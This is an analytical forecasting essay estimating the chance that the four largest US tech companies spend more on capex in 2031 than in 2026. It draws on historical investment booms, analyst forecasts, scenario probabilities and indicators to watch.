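Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have roughly an 80% chance of reporting more capex in 2031 than in 2026. Their combined spending also has a better-than-even chance of falling in at least one year along the way. Both estimates are largely judgement, because there have been few comparable booms and most published forecasts stop before 2031.

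### What happened after earlier booms

A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases. To get one here, a forecaster can pick a year in the middle of an investment boom and check whether spending was higher or lower five years later. The railway and telecom figures below are rough, because historical estimates differ in what they count.

| Boom | Rise | Fall from the peak | Five years after an early start | Five years after a late start |
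|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | Under £10m in 1844 to over £40m in 1847 | About three-quarters by 1851 | Higher (1844 to 1849) | Much lower (1846 to 1851) |
| US telecoms | Roughly doubled in the late 1990s, to about $120bn in 2000 | About half by 2003 | Higher (1996 to 2001) | Lower (1999 to 2004) |
| Meta | $19bn in 2021 to $32bn in 2022 | 12% in 2023 | About seven times higher (2021 to 2026) | Probably much higher (2022 to 2027) |

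A forecast that spending would be higher in five years was right for railways in 1844 and telecoms in 1996, but wrong for railways in 1846 and telecoms in 1999. Spending was growing fast at all four dates, and nobody can yet tell which of them 2026 resembles.

The rule of succession, a simple formula for small samples, shows how little three cases can settle. If spending ended higher in *h* of *n* cases, the estimated chance that it will end higher next time is

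(*h* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

With early start dates, spending ended higher in all three cases, which gives a probability of 80%, but with late start dates it ended higher in only one, which gives 40%. Even that range may be too narrow, because people remember booms that ended in crashes better than those that faded into steady growth, and because Meta's pause is part of the same data centre build-up that the forecast is about.

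The railway boom resembles AI most in its timing. Railway shares peaked in 1845, but construction spending kept rising until 1847, because companies already had Parliament's approval for their lines and could make shareholders pay the remaining instalments on their shares. Alphabet's purchase commitments could similarly delay a fall in its spending. But unlike most railway companies, Alphabet has another business, search advertising, that can pay for construction.

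Telecom companies borrowed heavily and built far more than customers needed. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Wall Street’s $800 Billion AI Data Center Bet Is Showing Cracks* (2026) puts spending on fibre from 1999 to 2001 at roughly $500 billion and estimates that 85–95% of the strands went unused for years. The $500 billion looks too high for the United States alone, since three years of spending on all equipment at the industry's peak rate would total $360 billion. The unused fibre is the more important difference from AI today. Thoelcke's *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (2026) reports that companies renting out AI chips say customers are lined up for years.

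Meta's pause is the closest match in company and type of equipment, but it was much smaller. The five largest American cloud companies together cut capex by only 3% in 2023, then raised it 56% the next year when the AI boom took hold. A forecaster can't count on a new source of demand to end the next pause as quickly.

AI servers also wear out much sooner than railway track, so companies will have to keep replacing them, but this will support less spending than the servers' original cost suggests because compute is getting cheaper. Vanguard puts the 2025 capex of the four companies and Oracle at $416 billion. If 65% of that went to servers that last six years, replacing them in 2031 would cost $270 billion at today's prices. If the price of compute keeps falling by a factor of 1.4 each year, the same capacity would cost about $36 billion.

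The size of past booms doesn't give a clear limit either. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) puts peak investment at 1.1% of US GDP for telecoms, 2.2% for American railroads and 3.6% for AI. The AI figure is twice Goldman Sachs's estimate for this year, so it must include future years or more kinds of spending. British railways reached about 7% of national income. At today's US GDP, these past shares would equal about $340 billion to $2.1 trillion a year.

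S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives a more useful account of how such booms end. Companies first invest because new equipment earns good returns, and they often keep investing when interest rates rise. Investment then falls for a period once the next investment no longer earns more than its financing costs. S&P Global found that AI spending was already higher relative to depreciation than dot-com spending was at its peak, but that its financing was not yet as fragile.

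Financing costs differ greatly between companies. Some bonds from CoreWeave, a neocloud, recently yielded around 18%, compared with about 5% for similar US government bonds (Prior, 2026, *Bloomberg Intelligence Slashes Neocloud Spending Outlook 40%*). If investors required 18% a year instead of 10%, $1 trillion of data centres would need about $300 billion in yearly revenue instead of $240 billion. Neoclouds may therefore have already reached the turning point, while the four largest companies, which can borrow much more cheaply, have not.

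### Forecasts for 2027 and later

Every major forecast for 2027 is for a rise, ranging from 25% to 60%. UBS is at the low end. In July 2026 it expected hyperscalers' capex to grow 76% to $673 billion in 2026, then 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028 (Masoni, 2026, *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*). Its 2026 figure is about $57 billion below the four companies' guidance. TrendForce is at the high end. In October it forecast more than $1.5 trillion for nine companies in 2027, up from about $1.3 trillion in its earlier forecast.

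Morgan Stanley expected hyperscalers' capital expenditure to grow 29% in 2027, according to 金融界's *摩根士丹利发声，超大规模云厂商资本开支未放缓，2027年增幅预计达29%* (2026). The same article reports that analysts' consensus for global cloud capex was $1.2 trillion and that Morgan Stanley thought the total could reach $1.4 trillion. These figures deserve less weight than the others because an AI system wrote the article and it is unclear whether the 29% corresponds to either total.

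Goldman Sachs raised its forecast during the year. In June it expected large technology companies to make $1.1 trillion of capital expenditures in 2027, assuming AI investment would reach 2–3% of GDP, as in past railway and car booms. Its upper case of $1.4 trillion was based on estimates of how much cash the companies could generate and how much they could borrow in the investment-grade bond market. The analysts' consensus at the time was $920 billion, according to 龙 (2026), in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*.

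By late September, Goldman expected five American companies to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, and the consensus had reached $1.1 trillion, according to 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026). The consensus had therefore risen about 20% in just over three months. Goldman also estimated that the companies would need about $300 billion in annual AI revenue to break even. That is 25 cents for each dollar spent in 2027, close to the 24 cents in the earlier payback calculation.

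Few published forecasts go past 2028. Kresnak and Baynes (2026), in *The AI buildout comes to the bond market*, report that analysts expect the four companies and Oracle to spend more than $1 trillion every year from 2027 to 2030. Vanguard gives the yearly figures as $1.1 trillion, $1.2 trillion, $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion, so analysts on average expect spending to stay nearly flat, with a small dip in 2029. S&P Global's consensus figure of $5.3 trillion by 2030 is almost the same as Vanguard's total for 2026 to 2030, but it probably comes from many of the same analysts, so it adds little independent support.

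An average forecast can also hide the busts that individual analysts expect. Suppose one analyst predicts $1.2 trillion in 2029 and $800 billion in 2030, and another predicts the reverse. Their average is $1 trillion in both years, even though each expects a $400 billion swing. A smooth consensus forecast is therefore weak evidence that spending won't swing sharply.

The newest forecast came on 7 December, when Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, lowered its estimate of neoclouds' capex for 2027–2030 from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion, according to 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). It also cut its forecasts for Microsoft by 11% and Amazon by 2%. According to Prior, the analysts blamed financing and permits rather than weaker demand. One of them, Mandeep Singh, said almost all the conditions that had favoured rapid expansion until mid-2026 had since weakened, according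 to 蕃新聞's *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成* (2026).

Even after the cut, Bloomberg Intelligence expects the combined capex of neoclouds and hyperscalers to grow about 40% in 2027 and by a high single-digit percentage in 2028. If neoclouds can't finance the capacity that customers want, the four companies may build some of it themselves. That could raise their capex for a while, unless the same lenders become wary of lending to the four companies too.

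| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Companies covered | 2027 | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | July | Hyperscalers | +25%, to about $840bn | +6% in 2028, to about $890bn |
| Analysts' consensus, from Vanguard | July | Five American | $1.1tn | $1.1–1.2tn a year to 2030 |
| Morgan Stanley | August | Largest cloud companies | +29% | None given |
| S&P Global Ratings | August | Six American | Over $1.3tn | Slower growth in 2028 |
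| Goldman Sachs | September | Five American | Over +50%, to $1.2tn | None given |
| TrendForce | October | Nine, including four Chinese | +60%, to over $1.5tn | None given |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | December | Hyperscalers and neoclouds | About +40% | High single-digit growth in 2028 |

The dollar totals cover different companies, so the growth rates are easier to compare. If the four largest companies spend $730 billion in 2026 and their spending then grows at UBS's rates, it will reach about $970 billion in 2028. At Bloomberg Intelligence's rates, using 8% for 2028, it will reach about $1.1 trillion. For spending in 2031 to be lower than in 2026, it would have to fall from its 2028 level by about a quarter in the first case and a third in the second.

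Forecasting platforms add little so far. Early in 2026, prices on Manifold's thinly traded prediction market *Google, Amazon, Meta & Microsoft Total Capex for 2027* implied a 26% chance that the four companies would spend less than $600 billion in 2027. They now plan to spend well over that in 2026, so their spending would have to fall by about 18% in a single year. The market counts cash capex and generally leaves out finance leases, so its result could differ from the totals used here.

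In August, FutureSearch's *Will there be a significant pullback in AI capital expenditures* (2026) gave a 13% chance of a pullback by the end of the year. Much of that 13% came from the wording of the question, so it is not an estimate of the chance that spending would fall. Three abandoned megaprojects might have been enough for a "yes" even if total spending kept rising, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google had all recently abandoned large sites.

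### One question with a clear answer

The question "Will Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together report more capex for 2031 than for 2026?" avoids this problem. The starting figure is $730 billion, the midpoint of the companies' guidance. IO Fund (2026), an investor site, puts the total at $732.5 billion. Capex for both years should be measured in nominal dollars, with finance leases treated the same way.

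The question names the companies because "the four largest spenders" might mean a different group in 2031. If Oracle overtook Meta, counting Oracle instead would raise the total and make a "yes" more likely. Even with the companies named, their capex leaves out buildings that partners pay for.

Spending will probably rise before any fall, which makes a lower final year harder to reach. If spending peaks and then falls, the fall that would bring it back to the 2026 level is

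required fall = 1 − (730 ÷ peak in billions of dollars)

The required fall is 27% from a peak of $1 trillion and 45% from a peak of $1.325 trillion. Spending would reach the higher peak in 2029 if it was $1 trillion in 2027 and then grew 15% a year. A drop like Meta's in 2023 would be too small in either case, but a drop like the one in US telecoms would be large enough in both.

With inflation at 3% a year, the companies would need to spend about $846 billion in 2031 to match $730 billion in 2026 dollars. Spending would have to fall only 15% from a peak of $1 trillion, or 36% from a peak of $1.325 trillion, to reach that level.

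### Three scenarios

Three scenarios cover the main possibilities. In the growth scenario, the companies spend more than $1.2 trillion in 2031 without a bust. They would reach that level if they spent $1 trillion in 2027 and about 5% more each year after that. In the plateau scenario, spending levels off or drifts down. In the bust scenario, spending falls by 30% or more from its peak over about two years, then partly recovers by 2031 if there is time.

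| Scenario | Probability | Likely 2031 capex | Chance that 2031 exceeds $730bn | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 40% | $1.2–2.5tn | 100% | 40 points |
| Plateau | 30% | $650bn–1.2tn | 90% | 27 points |
| Bust with partial recovery | 30% | $480bn–1.3tn | 49% | 15 points |
| All | 100% | | | 82% |

The calculation multiplies each scenario's probability by its chance of a higher final year, then adds the results:

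0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.49 = 0.82

The scenario probabilities are illustrative. Growth gets the most weight because it requires only modest spending increases after 2027, and because analysts' early estimates have usually been too low. But analysts' consensus for 2028–2030 falls in the plateau scenario, which is a reason not to give growth much more weight.

The 30% probability of a bust is a compromise. Two of the three historical cases ended in a bust, and according to Masoni, the Bank for International Settlements warned in June that disappointing returns could suddenly cut off financing and cause a long one. But customers still want more compute than they can get, and the four companies have large profits from other businesses. An estimate of 20% or 40% would also be reasonable.

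### How the timing and depth of a bust matter

The 49% comes from a simple model of the bust. Spending reaches $1 trillion in 2027 and grows 15% a year until its peak. It then falls for two years and recovers at 10% a year. If the peak comes in 2030, only the first year of the fall happens by 2031. The table gives 2031 capex, in billions of dollars, for three sizes of fall.

| Peak year | Capex at peak | 2031 after a 30% fall | 2031 after a 45% fall | 2031 after a 60% fall |
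|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1,000 | 847 | 666 | 484 |
| 2028 | 1,150 | 886 | 696 | 506 |
| 2029 | 1,323 | 926 | 727 | 529 |
| 2030 | 1,521 | 1,273 | 1,128 | 962 |

If spending peaks between 2027 and 2029, whether it is above its 2026 level in 2031 depends much more on the depth of the fall than on its timing. A later bust starts from a higher level but leaves less time to recover, and the two effects nearly cancel out. If spending peaks in 2030, it would still be well above its 2026 level in 2031, so the final-year comparison would show a rise even if spending was falling fast.

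The model assigns a 23% chance to a bust after a peak in 2027, 2028 or 2029, and 7% to one after a peak in 2030. It puts most of the risk on the earlier peaks because Goldman's Eric Sheridan expects supply to catch up with demand in the first half of 2028, according to 东方财富网's *高盛评Q2财报* (2026). Once it does, buyers will have less reason to pay high prices or order far ahead. The model excludes a fall in 2027 itself, which existing contracts make very unlikely.

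If the three sizes of fall are equally likely, spending is higher in 2031 than in 2026 in a third of the earlier busts and in all of those that follow a 2030 peak. Those cases account for 14.7 of the 30 percentage points given to a bust, or 49%. The next table varies the overall chance of a bust and keeps the ratio of growth to plateau fixed.

| Chance of a bust | Higher in 2031, if any peak comes in 2027–2029 | Higher in 2031, with the mix of dates above | Higher in 2031, if any peak comes in 2030 |
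|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 86% | 89% | 96% |
| 30% | 77% | 82% | 97% |
| 45% | 68% | 75% | 98% |
| 60% | 58% | 68% | 98% |

The estimate stays above 50% even when a bust is more likely than not, so a forecaster could believe AI spending is a bubble and still expect the companies to spend more in 2031 than in 2026. The last column rises slightly because a bust after 2030 requires four more years of growth first, while a plateau could settle below $730 billion.

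Changing the assumed depth of a bust has a moderate effect on the estimate. If every bust cut spending by at least half, as in telecoms and railways, 2031 spending would be lower in every case with a peak before 2030, and the overall estimate would drop from 82% to about 74%. A faster recovery would raise 2031 spending most after an early bust. If spending recovered at 25% a year instead of 10%, it would still reach about $860 billion in 2031 after a 45% fall from a 2027 peak.

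Adjusting for inflation lowers the estimate to about 77%, if the plateau scenario has a 75% chance of ending above $846 billion. The bust model barely changes, because all its outcomes above $730 billion also exceed $846 billion, although the lowest of them does so by less than $1 billion.

### A fall in some year is much more likely

Spending can fall along the way and still finish higher. Suppose the chance of at least one yearly fall by 2031 is 25% in the growth scenario, 80% in the plateau scenario and 100% in a bust. The overall chance is

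0.40 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.64

There is a 64% chance that annual spending falls in at least one year, but only an 18% chance that spending in 2031 is at or below the 2026 level of $730 billion. Spending can't end lower without falling at some point, so nearly three-quarters of the scenarios that include a fall still end above $730 billion.

Recent history gives a rough check on the 64% estimate. In Vanguard's figures, capex fell in one of the six years from 2021 to 2026. If each year has an independent one-in-six chance of a fall, the chance of at least one in five years is 60%. If capex is certain to rise in 2027, the chance over the remaining four years is 52%. Years aren't really independent, and six years from one boom are very little data, but these results don't suggest that 64% is wildly wrong. Vanguard's *Market perspectives* (2026) also notes that investment in past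 technology cycles could pause before wider adoption.

### Signs to watch

These signs should change the estimate that 2031 capex will be higher than 2026 capex.

| Sign | Would raise the estimate | Would lower the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The four companies' first full guidance for 2027 | $1tn or more | Less than about $850bn |
| Rents for a given model of chip | Steady or rising as new supply arrives | Falling for several months |
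| Users' payments for AI | Growing faster than developers' compute bills | Flat while compute bills rise |
| Demand for the four companies' bonds | Strong, at interest rates close to the government's | Weak, even at much higher rates |
| Purchase commitments for 2029 and later | Growing | Shrinking as old contracts run out |
| Memory prices | Rising | Falling sharply |
| Limits on new data centres | Faster permits and grid connections | Bans in several large states |
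| Buildings that partners finance and own | A smaller share | A larger share |

Bayes' rule gives a way to decide how far a sign should move the estimate. Suppose a sign appears before 60% of busts but in only 20% of other cases. Seeing it triples the odds of a bust from 30:70 to 90:70, or a probability of 56%. With the same mix of dates, the chance of higher spending in 2031 falls from 82% to 69%. Most signs are less informative and should move the estimate by only a few points.

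Orders for AI companies' bonds fell from nearly five times the amount on offer in February to less than twice in July, according to figures Masoni quotes from Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist. Parekh reports that AI debt issued worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Yet the four largest companies didn't cut their spending plans in response. Kresnak and Baynes suggest watching how much extra interest borrowers must offer on new bonds and how much of the borrowing moves into private deals. If only the neoclouds' borrowing costs rise, the estimate for the four largest companies should change little.

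Falling memory prices could lower spending even if interest in AI doesn't fall. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory will make up 68% of cloud companies' capex in 2027. At that share, halving the price of memory would cut the cost of the same equipment by 34%. If companies kept buying the same amount of compute, spending would drop from a peak of $1 trillion to $660 billion, which is below its 2026 level. If memory's share stayed at this year's 47%, spending would drop to about $765 billion. This would be good news for a forecaster who mainly cares about compute, but it would still make "no" a more likely answer to the question.

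Local opposition is so far a weak sign that spending will fall. Masoni reports that in July New York became the first state to impose a one-year halt on large new data centres, and that about 70% of US projects face some pushback. But companies can build elsewhere, and FutureSearch cites an estimate that cancellations had reduced forecasts of hyperscalers' own North American building by only about 1%. Bans in several states with a lot of data-centre construction would matter more, especially if the four companies lowered their total guidance at the same time.

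Slower growth alone should hardly change the estimate. Slok has said growth in hyperscalers' AI capex may have peaked, according to 中财网, and the scenarios already assume that. After 84% growth in the third quarter of 2026, even a strong 2027 would probably look like a slowdown. Guidance that implies less spending than the year before would be far more informative.

Several signs may also have the same cause. If users stopped paying more for AI, chip rental prices would fall, lenders would become cautious and companies would sign fewer new contracts, perhaps all within a few months. A forecaster who tripled the odds of a bust for each of these four signs would go from 30% to 97%, even though the last three mostly follow from the first.
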